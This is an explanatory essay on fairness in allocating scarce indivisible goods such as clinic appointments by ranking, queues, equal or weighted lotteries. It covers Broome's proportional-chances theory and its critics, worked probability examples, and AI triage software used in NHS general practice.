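# Should AI agents use weighted lotteries to allocate scarce indivisible goods?

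## The choice an allocating agent faces

A scarce indivisible good is something only one person can have, though several have some claim to it. Donor kidneys, school places and the last appointment of the day are examples. Hospitals and schools have long used rules to allocate such goods, and philosophers have argued about which rule is fair. Some organisations now let AI agents sort requests and book slots. These agents are software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks with little step-by-step supervision. Whoever sets up an agent for this work has to choose a rule for it. The agent can give the good to the person with the strongest claim, give everyone the same chance, or hold a weighted lottery, which gives people with stronger claims a better chance without shutting out those with weaker ones.

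### Scarcity and claims

Allocating a scarce good is harder when the good is also indivisible. *How to be absolutely fair Part I* (Wintein and Heilmann 2024) illustrates fair division with a man who owes 20 to one friend and 60 to another but has only 40 left. He pays 10 to the first and 30 to the second, so each recovers half of the debt. A kidney cannot be divided like this. Some other goods can be divided, but only in a way that defeats their purpose, such as a course of medicine cut too short to work. *We Should Not Use Randomization Procedures to Allocate Scarce Life-Saving Resources* (Fumagalli 2021) treats these goods in the same way as a kidney. One claimant gets the whole good and the others get nothing, but a lottery can divide the chance of getting it among them.

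A claim, in the narrow sense used here, is a reason, owed by the distributor to a particular person, why that person should get the good. Need, desert or an earlier promise can ground a claim. Fumagalli lists other candidates from the medical literature, including age, waiting time and willingness to pay, and leaves open which of them count. Some claims arise only when there is something to hand out. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, give the example of a job: the best candidate has no claim to work at a firm with no openings, but may have a strong one once a post comes up.

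A person can badly want a clinic appointment, and believe it would help, without having a claim to it. A claim requires the right kind of reason for the clinic to provide the appointment. According to Fumagalli, the mere fact that a person thinks she would benefit does not ground a claim. An agent that counted wishes as claims would end up favoring whoever asked most insistently.

A claim counts in favour of giving a person the good, but the claims of others can outweigh it. A right is stronger, because if one patient has a right to the slot, the agent must give it to her whatever the other patients need. Jain and colleagues take this contrast from the philosopher John Broome, whose 1990 theory of fairness is the starting point for most of the recent literature.

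Claims also differ from expected benefit, which is the good a person would get from the thing multiplied by the chance of getting that good. An operation that would add ten years of life, and that works half the time, has an expected benefit of five years. An agent that cares only about benefit looks for the allocation with the largest total, and then has no further reason to consider the people who lost. Jain and colleagues argue that claims persist after the allocation. The patient who did not get the kidney still had a claim to it, and one can still ask whether the procedure gave that claim due consideration. Expected benefit may be part of what makes a claim strong, but how large a part is disputed.

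Claim strength is how weighty a person's claim is compared with the claims of the others. Wintein and Heilmann give the example of two partners who split up after a joint project. One had worked on it one day a week and the other three, so the second partner's claim to the proceeds is three times as strong. In the debt case, the debtor promised to repay both friends, so their claims are equally strong and differ only in amount. With a single indivisible good, such as one kidney or one slot, everyone claims the same amount, so the claims can differ only in strength. Because strength is comparative, only the ratios matter, and strengths of 5, 3 and 2 are equivalent to 50, 30 and 20.

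### Five rules and one appointment

Suppose a clinic's agent has one specialist appointment to give out this week. Three patients, Ada, Ben and Cleo, all have a medical reason to see the specialist, and their claims have strengths 5, 3 and 2.

Under a ranking rule, the agent scores all claimants and gives the good to those with the highest scores, without any random draw. Ada gets the slot, and she would still get it if the strengths were 5, 4.9 and 4.8, because only the order of the scores affects the outcome.

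An equal lottery gives every eligible person the same chance, here one third. A weighted lottery gives people with stronger claims a better chance. The simplest version divides the strength of each person's claim by the total, which is 10, giving Ada a chance of 0.5, Ben 0.3 and Cleo 0.2.

In a near-tie lottery, the agent ranks people by the strength of their claims, then draws lots among those whose claims are too close to the top one to separate. Someone has to set that margin. If the clinic trusts its scores to within one point, Ada gets the slot outright because nobody else scores within a point of her. If it trusts them only to within two points, Ada and Ben enter a draw with equal chances. Cleo is left out, although she is within a point of Ben, because the margin is measured from the top score.

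The last rule is the queue, which is first come, first served, regardless of how strong each person's claim is. If Cleo rang at eight and Ada at noon, Cleo gets the slot.

| Rule | Ada (5) | Ben (3) | Cleo (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking rule | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal lottery | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Weighted lottery | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Near-tie lottery, margin of one point | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Near-tie lottery, margin of two points | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
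| Queue, if Cleo came first | 0 | 0 | 1 |

There are other procedures besides these five. The survey article *Allocative fairness* (2025) also lists markets among the prominent ones, and a private clinic could sell the slot.

A clinic can also combine a draw with an eligibility threshold, the minimum claim a person needs to enter. With a threshold of 3, Cleo cannot enter. The weighted lottery then gives Ada a 5/8 chance and Ben 3/8, while the equal lottery gives them 1/2 each. The near-tie lottery with the wider margin also gave them 1/2 each. For someone like Cleo, the threshold can matter more than the choice of lottery.

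When there are several slots, Jain and colleagues have the agent draw one person per round and remove each winner from the pool before the next draw. In each round, a person with claim strength *c* has a chance of *c*/*C*, where *C* is the sum of the strengths still in the pool. The same scheme covers a ranking rule, which puts all the weight on the strongest remaining claim, and an equal lottery, which spreads it evenly. With two slots, Ada wins the first with a chance of 0.5. If Ben wins it, which happens with a chance of 0.3, her chance in the second round is 5/7; if Cleo wins it, with a chance of 0.2, it is 5/8. Ada's overall chance of getting a slot is about 0.84, against 0.68 for Ben and 0.49 for Cleo. These chances are no longer in the ratio 5 to 3 to 2. Doubling the one-slot chances would have kept that ratio, but it would also have guaranteed Ada a slot.

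The rules require different amounts of information. A queue needs arrival times, and an equal lottery needs only a list of who is eligible. A ranking rule needs an order, or just the name of the top person if there is a single slot. A weighted lottery needs ratios, and judging that Ada's claim is five-thirds as strong as Ben's is harder than judging that it is stronger. Fumagalli points out that weighted draws may therefore take more time and money than ranking, even though people often recommend lotteries for their convenience.

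Two rules can also pick the same person for different reasons. The ranking rule gives Ada the slot because her claim is the strongest. The weighted lottery also gives it to her half of the time, but then the strength of her claim explains only why she held five tickets.

### Whose agent it is

The clinic's agent is an allocating agent, which decides among claimants on behalf of whoever controls the good. A personal agent tries to obtain the good for one user. If Ben tells an assistant on his phone to find him the earliest appointment, the assistant works for Ben. It should be honest and follow the clinic's rules, but it has no duty to weigh his need against that of two strangers whose circumstances it does not know. It also cannot hold a lottery for the slot, because the clinic controls who gets it.

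The allocating agent represents none of the three patients and owes impartiality to all of them, which rules out favouring Ben because he is charming or because his assistant writes good messages. But impartiality does not determine which of the five rules to use, since an agent can rank patients or draw lots impartially. The people who configure the agent must therefore decide whether it uses lotteries. Personal agents mainly complicate that decision, because they may book faster than patients who phone.

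### Software that already sorts and books

Some general practices in England already use software to allocate appointments. Patients of the National Health Service (NHS) usually start with a general practitioner (GP), and practices have to triage their requests, sorting them by urgency and sending them to the right place. Smart Triage, made by Rapid Health, does much of this automatically. A patient describes their symptoms and answers questions, and the software decides what kind of appointment is suitable and how soon. In April 2026 it became available inside the NHS App to more than a million patients. Until then, requests made through the app at most practices went to an inbox, and a receptionist or doctor was meant to deal with them within 24 hours. According to the NHS Innovation Accelerator's *24/7 GP appointment booking is now live in the NHS App*, a patient who needs an appointment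 can choose from 61 slots on average, and typically picks one three to seven days ahead.

Rapid Health and the buyer each set part of the rule. Under Rapid Health's *Service Definition* (2026), the company controls the clinical logic and buyers cannot alter it. The buyer decides which services, appointment types and pools of capacity each outcome leads to. GP at Hand's *What is Rapid Health Smart Triage and how does it work?* tells the practice's patients that they can usually book directly, and that a request goes to the clinical team if it needs further review or no appointment is available.

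GP Triage Ltd's *GP Triage* (2026) describes a competing product that divides the work in a similar way. An AI module questions the patient, and the system then classes the request as urgent, semi-urgent or routine. It tries to book a slot of the matching type, using slot types and capacity rules the practice has set. If there is no suitable slot, the practice's fallback rules may put the patient on the duty doctor's list or require them to telephone.

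Neither system fits neatly under one of the five rules. Building Better Healthcare's *NHS study reveals 73% reduction in GP practice waiting times*, on an evaluation of Smart Triage at one practice, presents the system as allocating by clinical need instead of first come, first served. The software does sort patients by need, since more urgent requests lead to earlier kinds of slot, but among patients sorted alike, the slot seems to go to whoever takes it first. Neither supplier mentions a draw. If such a system put Ada in a higher class than Ben and Cleo, it would treat the three much as a ranking rule does. If it put Ada and Ben in the same class, it would be treating them as nearly tied, and the slot would go to whichever of them took it first. The single specialist slot is a harder case than routine care, where the choice of 61 slots suggests that the scarce good is an early or convenient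 appointment, since most people will get some appointment in the end.

How much such software really decides is debatable. In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation*, a protocol for an independent evaluation, Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues (2026) write that final decisions in AI triage remain subject to human review and that fully automated systems are not yet widespread in the NHS. This is hard to reconcile with direct booking. GP Triage Ltd offers one way to do so: clinicians can see every request and can reassign or escalate it, but they need not do the first sorting. Human review in that sense means that clinicians can step in afterwards, and the software's allocation stands if nobody looks at the request again.

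Other tools leave the decision with staff. In a trial of PATCHS (ISRCTN, *AI triage in general practice*), the software flags urgent and emergency cases for the practice to deal with. The NHS's own tool sometimes directs the patient to a service itself and otherwise gives clinicians the information they need to set priorities. NHS England has promised it to all users of the app by April 2028 (*NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times*). Only software that itself decides who gets which slot is fully an allocating agent.

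### Where the views part

There are three main views on what rule such an agent should follow. The first is that it should give the good to the strongest claimant. Fumagalli defends this for most allocations of life-saving resources, but grants that some ways of ranking people, such as racist ones, are worse than a lottery. The second is that it should hold a weighted lottery. Jain and colleagues want many allocations that rely on machine learning to include this kind of chance. The third is that it should give equal chances, either to everyone above a threshold or only to people whose claims are nearly equal.

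They disagree first about whether Cleo has a complaint if she never had a chance. Those who think she does must then say how much benefit a clinic may sacrifice to give her one, since a weighted draw passes over Ada half the time. Another disagreement is whether uncertainty about the scores justifies a lottery. Shaw and colleagues put the accuracy of digital symptom checkers at roughly 48 to 90 per cent, and the difference between a score of 5 and a score of 3 may be partly noise. Jain and colleagues take uncertainty about claims as a reason to bring in chance. Fumagalli replies that in many real cases decision-makers can reliably tell a stronger claim from a weaker one, and that a weighted lottery can rest on bad reasons too. There is also disagreement about whether to judge each allocation by itself or all of them together, since one scoring model used by many clinics might put the same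 person last every time.

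## Chances in proportion to claims: the case for weighted lotteries

Cleo might complain that the clinic owed her some consideration and gave her none. John Broome's theory of fairness explains why that complaint might be fair. In his 1990 article "Fairness", he asks how drawing lots could ever be better than letting an expert choose, and his answer covers unequal claims as well as equal ones.

### Broome's argument

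Wu (2022), in *Fairness as comparative desert*, retells an example Broome often uses. A commander must send one soldier on a mission that will probably kill her. The available soldiers are alike except that one has talents that would make her better at the mission, though no more likely to survive it. If the commander adds up all the reasons, the talented soldier has to go, because everyone has the same interest in staying behind and her talent is the only difference. Broome thinks this would be unfair to her, because her usefulness doesn't weaken her claim to stay behind, which is as strong as anyone else's. He thinks the soldiers should draw lots unless the mission has to go flawlessly. Wu is unsure that commanders owe their subordinates fair treatment in the way that doctors owe it to patients, and if they don't, the theory fits medical cases better than military ones.

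According to Broome, the commander's mistake is to weigh claims against each other and satisfy only the stronger side. Weighing may be acceptable for ordinary benefits, but a claim belongs to a particular person, and outweighing it does not give that person her due. Broome therefore proposes that fairness requires claims to be satisfied in proportion to their strength, so equal claims require equal satisfaction and stronger claims require more. Piller, in *Treating Broome Fairly*, quotes Broome's caution that he does not want "proportion" taken too precisely. Broome stresses that weaker claims require some satisfaction too.

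Fairness in this sense concerns only how people fare relative to one another. A clinic that left the appointment empty would be perfectly fair to Ada, Ben and Cleo, since all three would get nothing. It would still be behaving badly, which Broome explains by a requirement separate from fairness, that people's claims ought to be satisfied, other things being equal. The two requirements often conflict.

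The clinic can't divide an indivisible slot in proportion to people's claims, because giving it to anyone leaves the others with nothing, but it can divide the chances of getting it. Broome describes a chance as a "surrogate satisfaction" of a claim, a partial stand-in for the good, and he applies proportion to the chances. Sharadin (2016), in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims*, uses the same fraction, a person's claim strength over the total, for shares of a divisible good and for chances of an indivisible one. Ada, who would get half of a sum of money, therefore gets a 50% chance of the slot.

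Broome thinks that when people have equal claims to a good, a lottery is fairer than picking someone outright but less fair than giving the good to nobody. On his view, a lottery is worth holding only if the benefit of using the good makes up for that loss of fairness.

Critics have challenged the word "surrogate". Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager argued in 1988 that a lottery divides an indivisible good into probabilities, so that if ten patients need two kidneys, each receives a one-in-five share of a kidney. Tim Henning and Peter Stone deny that a chance can stand in for the good, and they take this to refute Broome as well. Piller thinks their objection is sound but doesn't apply to Broome. Unlike cutting a loaf in half, dividing the chances leaves a whole kidney still to go to someone. On Piller's reading, though, Broome never claimed that the losers had received a substitute. How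 a clinic chooses among its patients is part of how it treats them, as is what they end up with. By using a lottery, the clinic treats patients with equal claims equally in how it chooses, even though they end up with unequal things.

Piller concedes that Broome's wording is ambiguous, and Broome does write that a lottery helps only if a chance counts as surrogate satisfaction of the claim. If chances must be worth something to the people who hold them, a clinic defending its rule has to explain what Cleo gained from a losing ticket. On Piller's reading, the clinic only has to show that the draw gave her claim its proper weight.

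### A claim that is barely weaker

The argument against reserving lotteries for exact ties goes back to Broome's *Selecting people randomly* (1984). Suppose two people are equally hungry and there is food for only one. It is fair to give each a 50 per cent chance. If one of them were very slightly less needy, a ranking rule would cut his chance from 50 per cent to zero. Broome finds it implausible that so small a change in need could make so large a difference to what is fair. A weighted lottery would reduce his chance gradually. With two claims of strength 5, each person has a chance of 0.5. If one claim falls to 4.9, its holder's chance falls to 0.495, and at 4 it is 0.44.

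Piller adds a related argument from Broome. Anyone who would use lotteries only to break exact ties must hold that the slightest difference between claims outweighs all the fairness a lottery would bring, which is hard to believe if fairness is an important good. Piller finds this argument convincing but grants that it begs the question against someone who denies that lotteries between unequal claimants are fair.

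The continuity argument counts against both the ranking rule and the near-tie lottery, which only moves the jump. With a margin of one point, a patient exactly one point behind Ada has an even chance, while a patient 1.01 points behind has none. But the argument does not establish proportionality, because many other rules also avoid jumps. A clinic could square the strengths, so that Ada, Ben and Cleo hold 25, 9 and 4 tickets. Ada's chance would rise to 0.66 and Cleo's would fall to 0.11, but a tiny change in anyone's claim would still change the chances only slightly. Getting from continuity to proportionality requires Broome's further idea that chances should follow claims as shares do. Since he does not want proportion taken too precisely, steeper weights may be compatible with his theory.

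### When fairness gives way

Broome accepts that the fair procedure is not always the right one. In *Kamm on fairness* (1998), he considers a rescuer who can save either five people or one. He argues that tossing a coin is the only fair way to choose, but that the rescuer should save the five without tossing a coin because the greater good overrides fairness.

Wu applies the same limit to two patients who need one kidney. If it would give Karl nine more years of life and Carla eleven, Wu thinks a draw at 9/20 to 11/20 is right, even if Karl wins. If it would give Larry one year and Mary nineteen, a draw at 1/20 to 19/20 could lose eighteen years for a small gain in fairness, so the doctor should treat Mary outright. Yet both draws lose 0.9 years on average, since Karl has a 45 per cent chance of winning, which would lose two years, and Larry has a 5 per cent chance, which would lose eighteen.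 The reason for treating the cases differently must therefore be either that Larry's small chance adds little fairness or that losing eighteen years is worse than the average suggests.

Piller develops the point about small chances by arguing that fairness itself can favour giving the good to the person with the stronger claim without a lottery. Suppose two colleagues finish a job early and one of them can go home. If their contributions justify chances of 51 and 49 per cent, sending the harder worker home outright takes a 49 per cent chance away from the other, while a weighted draw risks only favouring a claim that is almost as strong. Piller judges the draw fairer. If the chances would be 90 and 10 per cent, sending the harder worker home takes away only a small chance, while a draw might reward someone who did a ninth as much work. Here Piller thinks it fairer to let the stronger claim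 win. Broome's theory gives no threshold between these two cases, so whoever applies it has to judge when a draw is fairer.

Broome's 1990 summary was that a lottery is appropriate when fairness is important and the claims are equal or roughly equal. This covers far fewer cases than the proportional formula suggests. It is not clear that he would hold a draw between Ada, with a claim of 5, and Ben, with a claim of 3, and it is even less clear that he would include Cleo, with a claim of 2. Guaranteeing Cleo her 0.2 chance goes beyond what Broome clearly supported.

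A narrow reading does help with a well-known objection from Brad Hooker. One person needs a medicine to save her life, and another needs it to save his little finger. If a life matters about a thousand times as much as a finger, proportional chances would be roughly 999 to 1. Hooker asks how it could be right to take any risk of saving the finger instead of the life, and thinks it completely fair to let the stronger claim prevail. Piller agrees that she should get the medicine but denies that this conflicts with Broome's theory, since denying someone a tiny chance is only slightly unfair, while saving the finger would be very unfair. Piller also suspects that the size of the benefit sways people in Hooker's example, which is why the two colleagues in his own example compete for the same benefit, an afternoon off.

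If Hooker is right about large gaps between claims and Broome about small ones, there must be a point beyond which an agent should stop drawing lots and rank the claims instead. A fixed cut-off would bring back the kind of jump that the continuity argument was meant to remove, though a fall from a 5 per cent chance to none is much smaller than a fall from 50 per cent to none.

Hooker also rejects the idea that withholding a good can be fair. If someone owes money to two friends and burns it, he has treated them equally, but Hooker thinks he has treated both unfairly. Wintein and Heilmann agree. Under their formula, fairness requires satisfying people's claims as far as possible, and this takes priority over proportion when the two conflict. The disagreement makes little difference to the clinic, because Broome also thinks somebody should get the appointment.

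### Putting numbers on claims

Kirkpatrick and Eastwood (2014), in *Broome's Theory of Fairness and the Problem of Quantifying the Strengths*, argue that it is almost impossible to calculate the weights that a weighted lottery needs. Someone about to lose an arm has a stronger claim to a medicine than someone about to lose a finger, but it is hard to say whether the claim is twice as strong or fifty times as strong. Since fairness cannot require the impossible, they conclude that it does not require proportional chances. They add that Broome has ruled out the obvious remedies by arguing against leaving such decisions to authorities or fixed rules. Piller replies that Broome warned that experts can be biased, which is compatible with asking them how strong a claim is.

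Sharadin replies that the main objection reveals a gap in our knowledge but doesn't refute the principle. He compares the principle to Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. People rarely know their prior confidence precisely enough to apply the rule exactly, but they approximate it instead of rejecting it. The principle also requires only the ratios between the strengths of claims, not their absolute strengths. If two patients will both die without the medicine, Sharadin notes, their claims are equal, however strong they are. Any plausible theory of fairness must also consider how strong claims are, because no one thinks that a slightly stronger claim to a heap of grain entitles a person to the whole heap.

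That last point supports the theory more strongly than it supports the lottery. A clinic that only hands out appointments never has to divide grain, and if it allocates them by ranking its patients, it only needs to know their order.

The weights are obvious when claims are easy to measure, as when one colleague worked nine hours and the other worked one. For arms and fingers, Piller suggests that the person with the stronger claim should have a chance between about 75 and 98 per cent, and that one could pick a number from that range at random and use it for the draw. But if every number in the range is equally likely, this gives the same overall chance as a single draw at the midpoint, 86.5 per cent, so choosing the ends of the range in effect sets the weight.

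Before a clinic uses scores as weights, it also needs some reason to think that a score of zero means no claim at all. Piller points out that standard utility theory measures benefits on a scale with an arbitrary zero, which supports comparisons between differences but not ratios. Celsius is a scale of this type, so a day at 20 degrees is not twice as hot as a day at 10. A clinic's scores may be like that too. Adding 10 to every score would leave the order and the gaps unchanged, and the ranking rule would still pick Ada. But under a weighted lottery, the new scores of 15, 13 and 12 would lower her chance from 0.5 to 0.375 and raise Cleo's from 0.2 to 0.3.

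### Chances, outcomes and the source of claims

In *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, Lazenby (2014) accepts that a chance of getting a good partly satisfies a claim to it, but denies that this can compete with satisfying the claim itself. He puts fairness in outcome first, so fairness in chances matters only between options that are equally fair in outcome. On his view, Ada should get the slot without a lottery, even if her claim is only slightly stronger than Ben's.

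The continuity argument applies directly to Lazenby's ordering, since on that ordering the slightest difference in outcomes outweighs any difference in chances. But Lazenby also gives a reason to take chances seriously. Suppose that one patient had a chance at last week's slot and lost, while another has never had a chance. Other things being equal, it seems right to give the second patient a chance this week. David Wasserman holds that lotteries are valuable only as a way of showing that people have equal status. Lazenby argues that this view cannot explain why the second patient should get the chance, because it implies that the first patient's losing chance gave them nothing.

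Patrick Tomlin questions whether claims are the right starting point. If fairness consists only in satisfying claims proportionally, it applies only once people have claims, and it cannot be used to criticise how those claims are distributed. If a law gave war veterans a stronger claim to housing than anyone else, a lottery could give everyone chances in exact proportion to their claims, and people could still reasonably ask whether the law was fair. Broome might answer that a claim is a moral reason, which a law cannot create just by declaring it. But he offers no full theory of where claims come from, so he leaves open how to tell a real claim from one that a rule merely confers.

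### One person against a group

Sometimes one choice serves several people at once, as when a surgical team has time for either one long operation or five short ones. John Taurek argued in 1977 that it would be fair to toss a coin in such cases, while many others would simply help the larger group. Under Frances Kamm's procedure of proportional chances, which lies between these views, each person adds an equal share to their group's chances, so one person against five has a chance of 1/6. Broome rejects this as an account of fairness, since six people with equal claims should have equal chances, which only a coin toss gives them.

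Saunders (2009), in *A defence of weighted lotteries in life saving cases*, defends weighted chances against two critics. One of them, T. M. Scanlon, objects that a coin toss gives no weight to the additional people in the larger group, and he prefers to save the greater number. Saunders replies that Scanlon's rule can also give no weight to an additional person. If a second person joins the smaller side of a three-against-one conflict, the rescuer still saves the three. With proportional chances, the smaller side's chance would rise from 1/4 to 2/5.

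Scanlon also sees no reason to "reshuffle the moral deck" with a lottery. Saunders thinks this assumes that chance has already decided who is in which group. Suppose a ship with five people aboard breaks up, and luck puts four in a lifeboat and leaves the fifth in the water. Under a policy of saving the larger group, each had a 4/5 chance of rescue when they set out. A weighted lottery would cut that to 0.68, which is 4/5 × 4/5 plus 1/5 × 1/5, so all five should prefer the policy. But David, a fisherman who always sails alone, never had a chance of being in the larger group. Saunders allows that luck may even out over a lifetime of different emergencies, which would weaken David's objection to the policy. The objection is strongest where the same people are always in the smaller group.

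The other critic, Iwao Hirose, poses a dilemma. A is alone, while B and C are together, and each person starts with a third of the chances. If B and C cannot pool their shares, each group has a 1/3 chance of rescue, and nobody is saved the rest of the time. Raising both groups' chances to 1/2 avoids that waste, but the result is the coin toss. If B and C can pool their shares, a rescuer who draws the name of someone to leave behind will abandon them two times out of three, because drawing either name means leaving both.

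Saunders answers by drawing the names of people to leave behind one at a time, without tying B's fate to C's. If A's name is drawn first, no conflict remains, so B and C are both safe. If B's is first, a coin decides between A and C, and if C's is first, it decides between A and B. This procedure selects A for rescue with probability 1/3, B and C together with probability 1/3, and B alone or C alone with probability 1/6 each. When it selects only B or only C, the rescuer saves both, because leaving the other to die would help nobody. The final chances are therefore 1/3 for A and 2/3 for B and C, the same as Kamm's. Saunders does not claim that his procedure always gives proportional results, but it does for any two separate groups, because the group that wins is the one containing the person whose name would be drawn last, and everyone is equally likely to be last.

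Jens Timmermann's individualist lottery reaches this result more directly. Tank, Wendler and Carstensen-Mainka (2024), in *Absolute Fairness and Weighted Lotteries*, describe it as a draw with one lot for each person. The rescuer has to save the person whose lot is drawn, and then saves everyone else who can be saved along with them.

### People who belong to more than one group

Vong (2020), in *Weighing Up Weighted Lotteries*, argues that equal chances are sometimes impossible or implausible when groups overlap, so anyone who favours lotteries has to accept weights in some cases. Hausman (2022), in *Constrained Fairness in Distribution*, gives an example in which Ann, Bill, Chuck and Diane have equal claims, and a rescuer can save either the trio of Ann, Bill and Chuck or the pair of Chuck and Diane. Each person starts with a quarter of the chances. Ann's and Bill's quarters go to the trio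 and Diane's goes to the pair, but Chuck is in both groups, so he is saved either way.

One option is to split Chuck's quarter evenly, which gives the trio 5/8. Vong instead counts the people in each group whom Chuck could be saved without, and splits Chuck's quarter in proportion to those numbers. There are two such people in the trio and one in the pair, so the trio gets two thirds of the quarter, for a total of 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/6 = 2/3. An extended version of Timmermann's lottery gives the same result here. If Chuck's name is drawn first, the rescuer draws again from the three people who could be saved with him, two of whom are in the trio.

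| Rule | Ann, Bill and Chuck | Chuck and Diane |
|---|---|---|
| Save the larger group | 1 | 0 |
| Vong's lottery | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Timmermann's lottery, with repeated draws | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Chuck's quarter split evenly | 5/8 | 3/8 |
| Kamm's proportions, rescaled to add up to 1 | 3/5 | 2/5 |
| Coin toss | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Hausman then adds two options that no one should choose, saving only Ann and Bill or only Bill and Chuck, since the rescuer could save all three. If Vong's calculation includes these options, the trio's chance rises to 11/16 and Diane's falls to 5/16. Under Kamm's rescaled proportions, the trio's chance rises more, from 3/5 to 7/9. Hausman finds it implausible that Diane's fair chance should depend on options nobody should take. Deleting those options first would correct the chances, he says, but would not explain why the methods were sensitive to them. Timmermann's lottery with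 repeated draws avoids this problem because the extra options do not change who can be saved with whom.

Vong has a different reason to prefer his own method to Timmermann's. Suppose a rescuer can save the first 500 of 1,000 people, the last 500, or any two of them. With Timmermann's repeated draws, the second name has a 499/999 chance of coming from the same half as the first, so the rescuer is slightly more likely to save two people than 500. Vong calls that clearly unfair. His own lottery saves a group of 500 about two thirds of the time. But Tank and colleagues show that the same objection applies to Vong's lottery if the rescuer can save any three people instead of any two, because it then saves a group of 500 only about a quarter of the time.

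No formula can avoid such results altogether. If 1,000 people are in separate pairs and another 500 form one group, any lottery that gives everyone's claim equal influence will save only two people two times out of three. Tank and colleagues therefore suggest comparing lotteries by the expected share of people they save, without setting a minimum acceptable share. Hausman would give up the search for a single formula. He would save as many people as possible when the good is a life-saving medicine, but might put equal treatment first when it is a seat at a presidential inauguration.

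### When new claimants arrive

Claimants do not all turn up at the same time. A patient may ring while the clinic is still confirming the winner of a draw. Le Blevennec (2023), in *Fairness and Chance in Diachronic Lotteries*, discusses a dispute between Vong and Broome about such a case. Two sailors, A and B, fall overboard, and the ship has one buoy. B wins a draw for it, but before the captain can throw it, C and D fall in as well.

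Vong reads Broome's 1990 theory as excluding A from the next draw, because a fair chance has already given A's claim its surrogate satisfaction. If B, C and D then draw on equal terms, A and B each have an overall chance of 1/6, while C and D, who fell in later, each have 1/3 for no good reason. Vong would ignore the first draw and hold a new one among all four. He thinks losing a fair draw satisfies A's claim to a fair procedure but leaves A with a claim to the buoy.

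Broome objected that this gives B no credit for winning. B could win draw after draw, lose the one that happens to be last, and drown. Broome's alternative, which Le Blevennec develops, keeps A out of the new draw and gives B the chance A would have had in it.

| Second draw, after B has won the first | A | B | C | D | Overall chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal draw among B, C and D | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 for A and B, 1/3 for C and D |
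| Equal draw among all four (Vong) | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 each |
| Weighted draw (Le Blevennec) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 each |

Since the last two procedures give everyone the same overall chance, the dispute is about whether winning an earlier draw gives B any special claim. Vong thinks it doesn't. In Vong's example, B wins a defective buoy, which would save him but cause him a lot of stress. The captain then finds a good buoy and throws it to B, and throws the defective one to A. It would be absurd for B to complain that he didn't get the buoy he won. Le Blevennec reverses the case, so that B wins the good buoy but the captain throws him the defective one. B's life is still saved, but a complaint no longer seems absurd. She concludes that B has a claim to the buoy he won in both cases, and that the only reason he doesn't complain in Vong's case is that he got a better one. She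 accepts that B would therefore have some complaint even if he won a red buoy and got an otherwise identical blue one. The reversed case is good evidence that winning gives B some claim, although he could instead be complaining that he was left worse off than A for no reason.

Le Blevennec's procedure reduces Broome's worry but doesn't remove it. If a fifth sailor falls in after B has won twice, B has a 4/5 chance of winning the third draw and can still lose.

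Her examples involve equal claims, but the same method works for unequal ones if the winner keeps the tickets of everyone already beaten. Suppose Ben wins the clinic's draw with 3 of the 10 tickets, and a fourth patient, with a claim of strength 5, rings before the clinic has confirmed the slot. Ben enters a second draw with all 10 tickets against the newcomer's 5. His overall chance is 3/10 × 10/15, or 1/5, and the newcomer's is 5/15, or 1/3. These are the same chances they would have had in a single draw among all four patients. To run such a draw, an agent only has to remember the current winner and the number of tickets issued so far.

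## Giving the good to the strongest claimant: the case for maximizing

The clinic's weighted lottery would give the appointment to Ben or Cleo half the time. If Ada would gain more from the appointment than either of them, it would do less good whenever she lost the draw. People who want an agent to maximize benefit therefore think it should give Ada the appointment without a draw.

### What a draw costs

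Suppose for now that claim strength is expected benefit, so that the appointment would give Ada five extra months of good health on average, Ben three and Cleo two. The expected value of a lottery is the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by their chances, so it can't exceed the best outcome, which here is five months. Any lottery that gives Ben or Cleo a chance is worth less. The ranking rule gives Ada the appointment and yields the full five months. The weighted lottery yields 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 2, or 3.8 months, and the equal lottery yields 3.33.

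A person who has a chance of *c*/*C* of gaining *c*, where *C* is again the total of the claims, has an expected benefit of *c*²/*C*, a result that Segal (2004), in *Fair Bias*, derives for any number of claimants. Adding these up gives the sum of the squared claims divided by the sum of the claims, which for the clinic is 38/10, or 3.8 months. This total always equals the average claim plus the variance of the claims (their average squared distance from the average) divided by the average claim. An equal lottery yields only the average claim, so weighting adds the second term, which here is a little under half a month. When the claims are nearly equal, weighting adds almost nothing, but either lottery then yields almost as much as giving the good to the strongest claimant.

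With two claimants, a weighted lottery loses on average at most about 17 per cent of the best outcome. If the weaker claim is a fraction *x* of the stronger, the average loss is *x*(1 − *x*)/(1 + *x*), which peaks when *x* is about 0.41. The loss is small when *x* is near 1, because the weaker claimant gains almost as much as the stronger would have, and when *x* is near 0, because the weaker claimant rarely wins. An equal lottery would lose 29 per cent on average when *x* is 0.41, and almost half when one claim is tiny. A single draw can lose much more than these averages.

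All of this assumes that the clinic knows the benefits and that its choice of rule doesn't change them. When people know things about themselves that a planner can't see, a lottery can sometimes do better than any rule without one. *A Lagrangian Approach to Optimal Randomization* (2025) presents an economic model in which lotteries recover up to 27 per cent of the welfare lost to such hidden information.

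### Many weak claims against one strong one

The loss can exceed the 17 per cent ceiling when there are many claimants. Suppose one patient has a claim of 10 and a hundred others have claims of 1. She holds 10 of the 110 tickets, so her chance of winning is about 9 per cent. The lottery's expected benefit is about 1.8, compared with 10 if the clinic gave her the slot, a loss of 82 per cent. If another hundred people with claims of 1 applied, her chance would fall below 5 per cent, although her need had not changed. A clinic open to the public should expect something like this, because minor requests are common.

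An eligibility threshold deals with the problem. If the clinic admits only claims of at least 2, the hundred drop out and she gets the appointment. A threshold tied to the strongest claim also limits the loss. If everyone in the draw must have a claim at least half as strong as the strongest, any winner gains at least half of what the strongest claimant would, so the draw can't lose more than half of the possible benefit, however many people apply.

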